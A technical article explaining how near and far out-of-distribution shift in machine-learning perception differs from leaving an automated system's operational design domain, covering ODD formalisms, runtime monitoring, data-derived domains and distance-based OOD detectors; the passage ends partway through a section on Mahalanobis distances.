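# Near and far out-of-distribution shift relative to an operational design domain

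## Operational design domains and the two meanings of near and far

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design an automated system, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. The term comes from driving automation, but makers of automated ships, trains and farm machines now use it too. Many of these systems rely on models that learned from example data. The examples also cover a limited range of conditions, which nobody writes down and which may not match the ODD. When a system in service meets conditions unlike its examples, the difference is called distribution shift. A shift can be slight and leave the system well inside its ODD, or large and put it outside. Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers both sort shifts into "near" and "far", but by different criteria, so the same camera image can be near for the first group and far for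 the second.

### Training data and departures from them

Developers train a perception model on a finite collection of examples, such as road images with labeled vehicles and lane lines. Statisticians treat the collection as a sample from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, which determines how often each kind of input occurs. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes this division as common practice among people who build neural network monitors.

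Testing normally stays within the training distribution as well. Developers set aside some of the data before training and afterwards count the model's errors on it. This method relies on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, that each test item is drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. Where the assumption holds, the error count is a sound estimate of how the model will do in use. A lane-finding model that makes few errors on held-out images of dry summer roads deserves some trust on such roads, but its score is very weak evidence of how it will do in sleet.

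Collecting more data reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch point out that any finite sample of an open world leaves a gap between the data and the ODD. Rare events make up much of that gap, and a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent mild one.

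In covariate shift, the inputs change in how they look or how often they occur, but the correct label for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also uses the standard driving example, a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a lorry is still "lorry". Formally, for an input x with label y, the density p(x) changes while the conditional probability p(y|x) stays the same.

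Semantic shift is a change in content. When electric scooters appeared on city streets, many detection datasets contained none, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained on such a dataset to classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. The detector has no "scooter rider" class to choose instead. Hodge and colleagues call this kind of semantic shift label shift. They distinguish it from concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. For example, concept shift would occur if a road authority gave an existing sign a new meaning without changing its appearance.

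Research on OOD detection concentrates on new classes because, as Yang and colleagues explain, every label the model can give to a new class is wrong, so it ought to make no prediction. Under covariate shift the set of labels is unchanged and the model can still give the right answer, so researchers mostly treat the shift as a test of generalisation and expect the model to handle it. This distinction is a little too simple for a driving system, because a night image in which the model misses a stationary lorry is dangerous even though "lorry" is one of its classes.

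The kind of shift also doesn't determine whether a vehicle is still operating in the conditions it was designed for. Hodge and colleagues list, among the causes of covariate shift, a camera that begins to produce blurred images, which changes the inputs while the road, weather and traffic stay as specified. They also list rain heavier than the maximum the designers anticipated, which changes the inputs and takes the vehicle outside its specified conditions.

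### The domain that engineers write down

The usual definition of the ODD comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which also defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. An ODD comprises the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics, and other conditions. One example in *J3016* is a driverless vehicle whose ODD is limited to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

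An ODD records the conditions that engineers designed the system to operate in. It is not a survey of the conditions that occur in the world or a proof that the system works, and distinguishing these three things requires additional terms.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the SAE definition doesn't define "operating condition" or relate the ODD to any larger set. That larger set is the operational domain (OD), which contains all the conditions a system could meet, described by attributes such as road type, rain and speed. Suppose only two attributes mattered, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether pedestrians are present. The OD would then have six members, one for each combination, and the ODD of a system for motorways without pedestrians would have one. Speed and rain vary continuously,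 so a realistic OD is infinite. Engineers therefore describe the ODD with an ODD specification, a finite list of conditions on the attributes.

The target operational domain (TOD) is specific to a place of deployment. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines it as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience once deployed, some of which may lie outside the ODD. The current operational domain (COD) is the narrowest of these terms and covers only the values of the attributes at the system's present time and place.

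ASAM, an association that develops data standards for the car industry, uses these terms differently in its *OpenODD Concept Paper*. It applies "operational domain" to the actual conditions in the world, and treats the vehicle as having left its ODD when those conditions fall outside the design. In the vocabulary above, the COD has fallen outside the ODD. ASAM also corrects the common mistake of saying that a motorway feature that works by day and by night has two ODDs, when it has one that includes both.

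Shakeri's worked example is a system for motorways, with no pedestrians present, at speeds up to 60 km/h. Under the reading that Shakeri calls permissive, an attribute absent from the specification may take any value. The example sets no condition on rain, so the system would be allowed to drive in any amount of it. Adding a fourth condition, rain of at most 10 mm/h, excludes heavier rain. Here, the system with all four conditions is called the motorway function.

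The vehicle's OD contains every mixture of road, traffic, speed and weather. If a haulage firm deploys it on a coastal motorway with violent autumn storms, the storms are in the TOD but outside the ODD. At some moment on an ordinary day, the COD might be a motorway with no pedestrians, a speed of 54 km/h and 7 mm/h of rain, which satisfies all four conditions. An ODD monitor makes this check while the vehicle drives. The specification has no condition on daylight, so under the permissive reading, night driving is also inside the ODD, even if no one collected training images at night.

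A reading outside a limit does not always mean the vehicle has left the domain. SAE International notes that some conditions, such as bad weather and hidden lane lines, can change quickly, and that a brief change need not count as an exit. Its example is a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. The feature uses a digital map and the vehicle ahead to continue through a short stretch of faded lines, and asks the driver to take over only when a longer stretch follows. Two seconds of rain at 11 mm/h would similarly raise the question of whether a motorway function had left its ODD.

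### Near and far on a benchmark

An OOD detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The distance threshold is the value of the distance measure at which an input, or a whole batch of data, moves into another category. To compare detectors, researchers train a model on one image collection, show it images from other collections that they know are OOD, and count how often the detector distinguishes those images from images in the original collection.

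Benchmarks such as OpenOOD group out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD by their similarity to the training set, usually in classes and image style. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (Jung, Dipnall and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both. If a model was trained on some kinds of flower, photographs of other kinds are near-OOD because the classes are new but the type of picture is the same. If a model was trained on photographs of dogs, images of digits are far-OOD because the domain is obviously different as well as the classes.

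Researchers need this grading because it tracks difficulty. Near-OOD sets are more difficult to detect, and some authors call them "hard". Separating dogs from digits is an easy test for a detector, and an average over easy and hard sets could hide a failure on the hard ones. The grading also has to work for datasets that have no written ODD, such as a folder of flower photographs.

This grading is still rough. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) criticises the usual practice of sorting whole datasets by fixed rules about their meaning. It instead measures distances between datasets in the feature space of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and clusters them into near, mid and far. The label then depends on the training set. SVHN, a collection of digits from house numbers, falls in the mid group when the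 training set is one of the two CIFAR collections of small photographs, and in the far group when it is TinyImageNet. "Far" therefore describes a pair of datasets, and an image can be called far only relative to specified data.

### Near and far on the road

Safety engineers instead ask whether the shift stays inside the ODD. In this operational sense, near-OOD is a small shift inside the ODD and far-OOD is a large departure outside it. The boundary matters because the developers' responsibility changes there. According to Hodge and colleagues, developers make their safety claims with respect to the ODD, and nobody can assume that the guarantees hold outside it. Inside it, developers must argue that the system is safe, even for inputs that their data missed. ASAM therefore asks for a boundary with no fuzziness, on which every attribute in the chosen vocabulary has a definite place. A similarity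 score cannot supply such a boundary because no point on its scale naturally marks where a developer's obligations end.

A weakness of the operational terms is that they tie the size of a shift to the side of the ODD border, and the two do not always match. The motorway function at 61 km/h is just outside its ODD. The same function on an unlit motorway at midnight is still inside its ODD, but far from its training data if that contains only daytime images. Neither case is "near" or "far" in the operational sense. The side of the border must come first when deciding what the vehicle may do, and the size of the shift then affects how likely the model is to fail.

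*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) proposed a safety engineering approach to the size of the shift, using qualitative levels that run from in-distribution through near-distribution and "somewhat OOD" to far and very far. Certifiers would estimate how often a system in use would meet each level and match that frequency to a required performance at that level. The levels are meant for operational use, but they measure departure from the training distribution, so a system could meet the requirement at every level without anyone having checked its operating limits on speed or rain.

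The two criteria can disagree about an input because they apply to different descriptions of it. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD distribution, which people describe in terms of weather, road features and traffic participants, from the sensor-data distribution, which consists of pixels or laser points. Some ODD attributes barely affect the sensor data. For example, a single camera frame taken at 61 km/h looks like one taken at 59 km/h. Other differences change the whole image without violating any ODD condition, as nightfall does for the motorway function. Abrecht and colleagues add that no specification can go down to the level of pixels, because the combinations are practically infinite. Any ODD will therefore contain a great deal of unspecified variation.

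Traffic signs are an example of the disagreement in the other direction. Hodge and colleagues imagine a sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign with few training images is inside the ODD, even though the model may not have learned it, while a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. On a benchmark, both would plausibly count as near-OOD, since each is a small painted plate in an ordinary street scene. But a safety engineer would respond to them differently, by adding training data for the rare European sign and by keeping the car in Europe to avoid the Chinese one.

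*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with cameras that guide aircraft to a runway, states that the in-distribution domain and the ODD are in theory unrelated, so OOD inputs can lie inside the ODD and in-distribution inputs outside it. For example, if the recording car for the motorway function sometimes drove at 80 km/h, the training set contains conditions that the specification forbids.

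The same work introduces a third set, the model scope, which contains the inputs on which a particular model is correct. It overlaps the other two sets but coincides with neither. A model may be correct on a scene outside its ODD, but the designers can take no credit for that, since the scene should never have reached the model. A model may also be wrong about an ordinary in-distribution scene, in which case neither an ODD monitor nor an OOD detector would raise an alarm, even if both were working flawlessly.

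### How much "out-of-distribution" leaves open

Part of the confusion comes from the term "OOD" itself. Hodge and colleagues use it both for inputs outside what the model has learned and for inputs outside the ODD, and they treat detecting an exit from the ODD as part of OOD detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses "OOD threat" only for inputs that are unlike the training data but still inside the ODD, and calls everything outside the ODD an "ODD violation". The narrower usage is safer because it stops a good detection score from being mistaken for evidence that the system can detect when it is outside its limits of speed, place or weather.

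Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, find the term ambiguous even within machine learning. They criticise the standard definition, on which data are OOD if their distribution differs from the training distribution. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Footage from the same car on the same road on two successive days will differ a little in light and traffic, and therefore in distribution, but nobody wants an alarm on the second day. The definition also applies to distributions, whereas a vehicle has to judge one image at a time, and an unusual image may be a rare case from the training distribution.

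Farquhar and Gal separate OOD data into transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Judging by the names, the motorway function could encounter or be tested on all four. Training images with artificial rain added would be a transformed distribution, and footage from another country's motorways would be a related one. Images of anything the training set leaves out, such as kitchens or flowers, would belong to a complement distribution, and scenes that engineers construct for testing would be synthetic.

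None of the four types of shift determines whether an input is inside or outside the ODD. Artificial rain at 8 mm/h and at 12 mm/h comes from the same transformation, but only the heavier rain exceeds the ODD's limit of 10 mm/h. Farquhar and Gal worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general, and they ask researchers to state which shifts their work covers. A detector that always rejects pictures of kitchens may still be unable to detect rain above 10 mm/h.

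## Comparing the current operational domain with the specified one

An ODD monitor on the motorway function must repeatedly check during a drive whether current conditions meet the specification. Shakeri reduces this check to a short, easy calculation, but it assumes that the vehicle has the correct current value of every relevant attribute and that the engineers listed the right attributes.

### From attributes to a yes-or-no test

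Shakeri starts with a set of attributes, A₁ to Aₙ. Each attribute has a data type, which is the set of values it can take. For the motorway function, road type takes one of three named values, the presence of pedestrians is true or false, and speed and rain are real numbers. Each attribute takes a value at a particular time and location.

The OD is the product of the data types:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

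Its members are all the tuples that contain one value from each data type. For the motorway function, these include (motorway, false, 54 km/h, 7 mm/h) and (rural, true, 130 km/h, 40 mm/h), whether or not any vehicle ever meets those conditions. The list of attributes is a modelling decision. Shakeri mentions the type of asphalt, which some standards might include because it affects handling and others might leave out as too detailed.

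A statement consists of an attribute, a comparison sign and a value, such as "rain ≤ 10 mm/h". The specification joins the statements with "and" (written ∧), which makes it true only when every statement is true:

Spec = (road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrians = false) ∧ (speed ≤ 60 km/h) ∧ (rain ≤ 10 mm/h)

The ODD is then the set of all tuples in the OD that make Spec true. Shakeri gives the speed limit as "up to" 60 km/h in words but "less than" 60 km/h in symbols, so the two versions differ on whether the ODD includes a vehicle travelling at exactly 60 km/h.

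The COD is a single tuple, with the values for the current time and the vehicle's current coordinates. To run the test, the monitor puts these values into the specification:

COD ∈ ODD exactly when Spec(COD) = true

The tuple with 7 mm/h of rain passes. If the rain rises to 12 mm/h, the fourth statement becomes false, and so does the whole specification.

The result is true or false, not a distance. Speeds of 61 km/h and 160 km/h both give "false". An engineer could subtract each reading from its limit to get a margin, say 1 km/h for speed or 2 mm/h for rain. But to combine the margins into one distance, someone would have to decide how many km/h of speed count as much as 1 mm/h of rain, and subtraction can't give a distance between a regional road and a rural one. The combined distance would also be measured to the border of the ODD, whereas near and far in the benchmark sense depend on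 the distance to the training data, which the test doesn't use.

### Attributes that nobody measures or lists

A vehicle can only test the attributes it can measure. Shakeri's example is a vehicle that cannot detect smoke in the air. If its specification forbids smoke, the monitor cannot evaluate that condition, and the formalism allows only true or false, not "unknown", so the designers have to pick a default. If they treat the condition as false, the vehicle never drives, and if they treat it as true, the vehicle may drive into smoke.

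ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the international standard ISO 34503, requires manufacturers to define ODD attributes that the driving system can monitor, though a safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring during trials. Such attributes are hard to define for ordinary weather. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024), a talk given in November 2024, uses the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. The system works on the Autobahn in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels, and it asks the driver to take over in heavy rain or heavy fog. A digital map can supply the number of lanes and the location of tunnels, but identifying "heavy" fog requires a sensor, a unit of measurement and a limit.

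The specification may also omit an attribute, which leaves it unrestricted under Shakeri's permissive assumption. Engineers may omit smoke, for example, because they chose sensors that work well in it and decided that a limit was unnecessary, or because they never thought about it. Under the permissive assumption, operation in smoke is allowed in both cases.

ASAM recommends the opposite default for a whole specification. In its restrictive mode, any attribute value that no statement allows is outside the ODD. The motorway function as written could not drive at all in this mode, because none of its four statements allows either daylight or darkness. Its engineers would have to go through the vocabulary and decide about each attribute, which is tedious but probably useful. ASAM also advises stating numerical limits in either mode. Otherwise, a permissive specification with no condition on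 lane width would allow an ordinary car to drive in a lane 1.5 metres wide.

Neither default helps the monitor with an attribute that is missing from the vocabulary, because the monitor has no statement to evaluate when the condition appears. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. It cites the argument that a restrictive ODD at least makes clear that unforeseen conditions are outside it, which may settle who is responsible after an accident.

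*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines "novelty" as data that satisfy all the written limits but would have fallen outside if the engineers had included one more parameter. Its example is a model for take-off whose ODD limits altitude and airspeed but not air temperature. At 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3, both readings are within the limits, yet the model gives a response that suits Mach 0.225 because its inputs don't capture the effect of temperature. Kaakai and colleagues concede that runtime monitoring may not detect novelty, since engineers who could detect it would already have included the relevant feature in the ODD. The best hope during operation is that the wrong response falls outside the range of permitted outputs, where a separate check can catch it.

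### Measurement error near a limit

Even when an attribute is listed and measured, the measurement has some error, and near a limit a small error can change the result of a yes-or-no test. Suppose the motorway function's rain sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm/h. If the true rainfall is 10.5 mm/h, just over the limit of 10 mm/h, about 31 per cent of readings will be at or below the limit, and the monitor will wrongly report that the vehicle is inside its ODD. If the true rainfall is 9.5 mm/h, about 31 per cent of readings will wrongly place the vehicle outside it.

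The engineers can add a safety margin by setting the monitor to react at 8 mm/h. The chance of missing a true 10.5 mm/h then drops to about 0.6 per cent. But at a true 8.5 mm/h, which the specification allows, the monitor will report an exit about 69 per cent of the time. Changing the limit makes one error less likely and the other more likely, while a better sensor reduces both.

For some attributes, the correct reading is unclear. Shakeri asks whether a monitor should treat an object on the road as a point or give it an effective radius. The choice matters for the statement about pedestrians if someone is standing half a metre beyond the edge line. Shakeri describes measurement techniques for the COD as largely unstandardized and leaves the treatment of errors to later work. Even with ASAM's sharp boundary, users must classify every uncertain reading as in or out. This may be necessary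 for a vehicle that has to act, but it hides the fact that the classification is much less certain for a reading of 9.9 mm/h than for one of 2 mm/h.

### One moment and a window of data

The COD is a single tuple describing one moment, so it has no spread and contains no information about how often anything occurs. Many measures of distribution shift compare two collections of data. To use such a measure, a monitor has to gather a window of recent readings and compare the whole window with the training data.

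The window takes time to fill with readings from new conditions. Suppose the monitor keeps the last 60 seconds, with one reading per second, and a vehicle using the motorway function enters a fog bank at 60 km/h. After 15 seconds the vehicle is 250 metres into the fog, but three quarters of the readings in the window still come from clear air. The window contains only fog readings after a full minute, or one kilometre. A shorter window reacts sooner, but it estimates the distribution from fewer readings, so ordinary fluctuations are more likely to look like a shift. Taking more readings per second only partly makes up for this, because successive readings from the same fog are nearly identical.

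The ISO draft, by contrast, requires the vehicle to know the values of its ODD attributes in near real time, and it calls for monitoring that forecasts an approaching boundary early enough for the vehicle to respond. A window of past readings is poorly suited to that. Shakeri's formalism offers a partial solution because it also defines a "local operational domain", the tuple of values at any time and place, including places the vehicle has yet to reach. If a map or weather service supplied the values for a point 500 metres ahead, the monitor could run the same test on them.

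Checking some specifications requires a record of past conditions. In one example in the ISO draft, an ODD boundary allows up to two minutes of heavy rain. A single tuple with a rainfall of 12 mm/h is not enough to tell whether the two minutes have passed. It would be enough if engineers added an attribute for how long the heavy rain has lasted.

### How often conditions occur and combine

A list of allowed ranges does not include how often each condition occurs. Suppose the motorway function misses a vehicle in 1 of every 1,000 dry frames and in 20 of every 1,000 rainy ones, with all the rain below 10 mm/h. It then misses a vehicle in about 1.2 of every 1,000 frames on a motorway where it rains 1 per cent of the time, and in about 8.6 where it rains 40 per cent of the time. The error rate is about seven times as high on the rainier road, although the specification is the same and every COD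 on both roads passes the test.

Abrecht and colleagues supply the missing frequencies with their ODD distribution, which the distribution of sensor data depends on. They care about frequencies because safety engineers commonly calculate risk as exposure multiplied by severity, and exposure is a frequency. If a test set contains too little rain, its average error will be a poor estimate of the error on the rainy motorway, even if the set includes every type of weather the specification allows.

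A distribution is hard to specify fully because, as Abrecht and colleagues think, it is practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world. They suggest using the ODD to plan where and when to record, and relying on varied recording on real roads to capture unspecified details. A distribution also has no natural boundary between permitted and forbidden conditions. Rain of 11 mm/h may be only slightly less probable than rain of 9 mm/h, and the two probabilities don't show that one is forbidden. A system in service therefore needs the set of permitted conditions to decide what it may do, as well as the distribution to estimate how well it will perform.

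Combinations cause further trouble. If engineers give each attribute its own range, the ODD includes every combination of the allowed values, and some of those may be unsafe. The ISO draft has the example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry but only at 40 km/h in rain. Separate ranges cannot express this, but Shakeri's grammar can, because it allows "not" (written ¬) in front of a joint condition:

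¬(rain > 0 ∧ speed > 40 km/h)

In a talk, Shakeri uses the distance at which a system has to detect objects to derive a similar rule, that a system with only a camera must not drive at 130 km/h at night. Such rules exclude only the combinations that someone thought of, so the specification can still allow others that never happen. In the take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues, altitude may reach 15,000 feet and airspeed may be zero, but an aircraft will not stand still at 15,000 feet because no runway is that high.

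Checking the range of each attribute separately can also make a dataset look more complete than it is. Ten attributes with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but three recordings could contain every value of every attribute. A checklist of values would then be complete even though almost all the combinations were missing.

Engineers can add frequencies to a specification. Kaakai and colleagues describe an ODD by its parameters, their admissible ranges and, where relevant, the distribution of occurrences over time. ASAM's language includes probability and uncertainty as optional elements. But the membership test does not use this information, so a monitor that runs only this test will not detect that a rare but permitted condition now occurs daily.

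### A map of the gaps

Hodge and colleagues draw the relation between specification and learning as a map. The outermost region, W, contains all the data that the system could encounter. Region C, inside W, is the ODD. Region M is what the model has learned, and it only approximates C. The part of C outside M is a gap caused by insufficient or erroneous data. M also has holes, labelled B, where the data were available but training failed to make good use of them.

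In their example, the Chinese traffic sign is outside C, and the rare European one is inside C but outside M. For region B, they imagine that developers chose the training settings with the highest overall score, and that the resulting model happened not to learn one particular sign. In a system with full (level 5) automation, the ODD covers the whole world, so C equals W and the region outside the ODD disappears, but the other gaps remain.

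On this map, Shakeri's test checks only the border of C. A COD that passes may still be in the part of C that the model never learned, or in one of the holes. An OOD detector has some chance of catching the first case, because the inputs there are unlike the training data. The holes are harder to detect. Hodge and colleagues count them as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, but if OOD means "not drawn from the training distribution", a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn is in-distribution. A detector that compares inputs with the training data would probably not flag it.

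The map also has no separate region for inputs that the model has learned but the ODD excludes, such as the motorway footage recorded at 80 km/h. This omission is harmless for an argument about missing knowledge, but it matters more when engineers try to define the ODD's boundary from the recordings.

### Deriving the domain from data

If a written ODD and the data do not match, one response is to use the data to correct the ODD, or even to define it. Kaakai and colleagues use the data to correct it. They start from requirements that specify all the foreseeable conditions for an aircraft, and allocate part of these conditions to each layer of the design, down to the individual model. In their take-off example, the component that contains the model must handle speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Take-off data from below sea level are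 too scarce for learning, so they restrict the model itself to altitudes at or above sea level.

In service, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the specified limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft or they missed a requirement. If they missed a requirement, the "as-operated" ODD extends to Mach 0.5 while the "as-specified" ODD still ends at Mach 0.4. The recorded speeds are not enough to determine which explanation is right, so someone has to review the purpose of the system, decide, and rewrite the ODD if necessary.

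Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain itself from recordings. They treat each recorded condition as a point in the space of attributes and place a bell-shaped function around it. The function αᵢ(x) equals 1 at record i and falls towards 0 as the condition x moves away. They combine the functions for all N records into one score, called the affinity:

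α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition is inside the domain if its affinity is at least ζ, a threshold between 0 and 1. Two records that each contribute 0.6 give an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so several nearby records support a condition more strongly than one does. The spacing of the records determines the width of the bells, which are wide enough to join up in dense areas and much narrower around an isolated record.

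Christensen and colleagues set ζ by holding back some of the records and choosing a tolerable rate of false exclusions, such as 10 per cent of future conditions from the same source. If they also have records of forbidden conditions, their program shrinks the bells that contribute most at those points until the affinity there is below a fixed ceiling. Unlike Shakeri's test, the method produces a graded score before a yes or no, so a system could use a falling score as an early warning. The shape of the domain still doesn't reflect how often each condition occurs, because the program first merges repeated records of the same condition.

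The first tests used artificial domains with known borders and mainly compared the method with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records. On a scale of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored 0.855 on a domain of two separate blobs and 0.775 on a banana-shaped one, while the hull scored 0.488 and 0.338. The two were about equal on a ring. The method did badly on a domain with five attributes and sparse data. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the default rule for the width of the bells gave an overlap of at most 0.029 there, while narrower bells reached up to 0.591. Calibrating the threshold kept the rate of false exclusions on target even in this domain, but road ODDs have many more than five attributes.

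The realistic test used data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one. The true ODD was known, so Christensen and colleagues could check the derived domain against it on a million points. More than 99 per cent of the points the method placed inside the domain belonged to the ODD. But with the threshold set for 10 per cent false exclusions, the method recognised only 59 per cent of the valid points for the vertical component and 46 per cent for the horizontal one. These figures probably overstate its performance, because half of the million points were deliberately chosen close to recorded states. The 10 per cent rate applies to conditions like those recorded, and the larger losses come from parts of the ODD that the recordings did not cover.

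Another test excluded a region from the vertical component's domain. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of points from that region. The paper's method accepted 4.2 per cent without any examples from the region, and 0.55 per cent with them. This is good evidence that the method excludes gaps in the data, but the test doesn't show whether the ODD should exclude them too.

A learned domain is of limited use to a developer who is looking for missing data. If a team derives the ODD from its training data and then compares the two, it will find almost no gaps, because conditions without records are outside the ODD by construction. On the map by Hodge and colleagues, this moves the border of C inward towards the border of M. The unlearned part of the ODD no longer appears on the map, but the conditions in it, such as night on the motorway, still occur.

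The collision-avoidance test was able to expose a large gap because the true ODD was available from another source. A domain derived from one dataset can also expose gaps in another. For example, comparing training images with a domain derived from the logs of a fleet in service could reveal that the images contain no night driving. In operation, a low affinity is a useful sign that the vehicle has met a condition missing from the records, but it does not indicate whether the condition is legitimate and the developers forgot to record it, or whether the system should avoid it. A missing attribute is a worse problem, since no method can derive a temperature limit from records that do not include temperature.

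Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain includes unsafe conditions that were recorded and excludes valid conditions that were not. The motorway footage at 80 km/h would therefore raise the speed limit of the derived ODD unless someone had labelled it as forbidden. They have not evaluated the method under a shift between development and operation. They offer it as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, alongside expert knowledge, and the results support roughly that limited use.

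### Official vocabularies that conflict

All these comparisons require keeping the specified, actual and recorded conditions apart, which is harder because definitions of the COD differ. The ISO draft defines it as the real-world conditions the system is experiencing, while Shakeri builds the COD tuple from measured attributes. Suppose the true rainfall is 11 mm/h, the sensor reads 9, and the ODD's limit lies between the two. If the monitor reports that the COD is inside the ODD, it is wrong under ISO's definition but correct under Shakeri's.

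The definition of the TOD also changes. In the draft, as in BSI's definition, the TOD covers whatever a system may experience once deployed. In the published ISO 34503, as Shakeri quotes it in the talk, it covers the conditions in which the system "will be expected to operate". Autumn storms on the coastal motorway clearly belong to the TOD under the draft wording, but it is doubtful whether they do under the published wording, because the haulage firm may expect its lorries to stay parked in a storm. BSI's April 2023 vocabulary names the ISO standard as its source but uses the draft wording. In both versions, the TOD is distinct from the ODD.

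"Operational domain" has at least three meanings. ASAM uses it for the actual world, Shakeri for all possible combinations of values, and Kaakai and colleagues for a specification of all foreseeable conditions. Shakeri objects to a fourth meaning, the sum of all current operational domains, because it would leave out any condition that no vehicle has met yet.

The sharpest conflict is in FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), from a European taxonomy for automated mobility. It gives the SAE definition of ODD, then lists "current operational domain" (COD) and "target operational domain" as known synonyms. If they were synonyms, a monitor checking whether the COD is inside the ODD would be comparing the ODD with itself, and no vehicle could leave its ODD.

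The same problem would arise in planning a deployment. In an example from ASAM, a city has cyclists, fog, snow and dense traffic, and a vehicle's ODD excludes all four. Comparing the two lists shows that the vehicle must not drive itself there. But even ASAM labels the city's list a "City ODD", when a list of a place's conditions would be a TOD in ISO's terms.

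## Distance measures and the thresholds set on them

Shakeri's test shows whether current conditions are inside the ODD, but not how large a shift is. To call a shift near or far, engineers need a distance and at least one threshold on it. They can measure how far one input or a batch of recent inputs is from the training data, or how far current conditions are from the limits in the specification. The results can differ greatly for the same vehicle at the same moment.

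### From one input to the training data

An OOD detector usually runs an image through the trained network and compares the activations of a late layer, a list of numbers called the feature vector. It rarely compares raw pixels, because two photographs of the same lorry can differ in nearly every pixel if the lorry has moved a metre. Laser scans are even harder to compare. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that the density of points varies and scans are often incomplete, which makes it difficult to clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

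The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector x lies from the mean μ of the training data, in units of the data's own spread:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each component varies and which components vary together. If the components are independent, the calculation simplifies to dividing each deviation by its component's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

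Suppose the training data for the motorway function have a mean rainfall of 4 mm/h with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a mean speed of 45 km/h with a standard deviation of 8. Rain of 7 mm/h is 2 standard deviations above the mean and a speed of 57 km/h is 1.5 above, so D = √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. A speed of 33 km/h in the same rain also gives 2.5. This calculation ignores the tendency of drivers to slow down in rain. If the correlation between rain and speed in the training data were −0.5, the full formula would give 3.51 for the faster vehicle and 2.08 for the slower one, because only the faster one goes against that tendency.

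*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version of the Mahalanobis detector for models that sort images into classes. The detector stores a mean feature vector for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. This takes little compute, but it assumes that the features of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud, which may not be true of deep networks. The assumption can fail even for speed. If half the recordings come from traffic jams at about 10 km/h and half from moving traffic at about 55 km/h, the mean is 32.5 km/h. That speed has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the score of a perfectly typical input, although nobody recorded it.

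The k-nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about shape. It is the average distance from x to the k closest training records:

dₖ(x) = (1/k) × (‖x − x₍₁₎‖ + … + ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖)

At 32.5 km/h the closest records are more than 20 km/h away, so the score is high. However, the detector has to keep the training features and search them for every new input.

Both distances work better on far-OOD images, in the benchmark sense, than on near-OOD ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a new class in a familiar style of picture has features close to the training data. They also found that some training records have extreme features, and that these records lie closer on average to near-OOD images than to ordinary in-distribution ones. They therefore clip extreme values to a limit, set at a percentile of the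 training data, before computing distances. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis distance is effective for far-OOD inputs but unsatisfactory for near ones, and combines it with a nearest-neighbour distance.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is another remedy for near-OOD inputs. It subtracts the squared distance to the training data as a whole from the squared distance to a class:

R_c(x) = D_c(x)² − D₀(x)²

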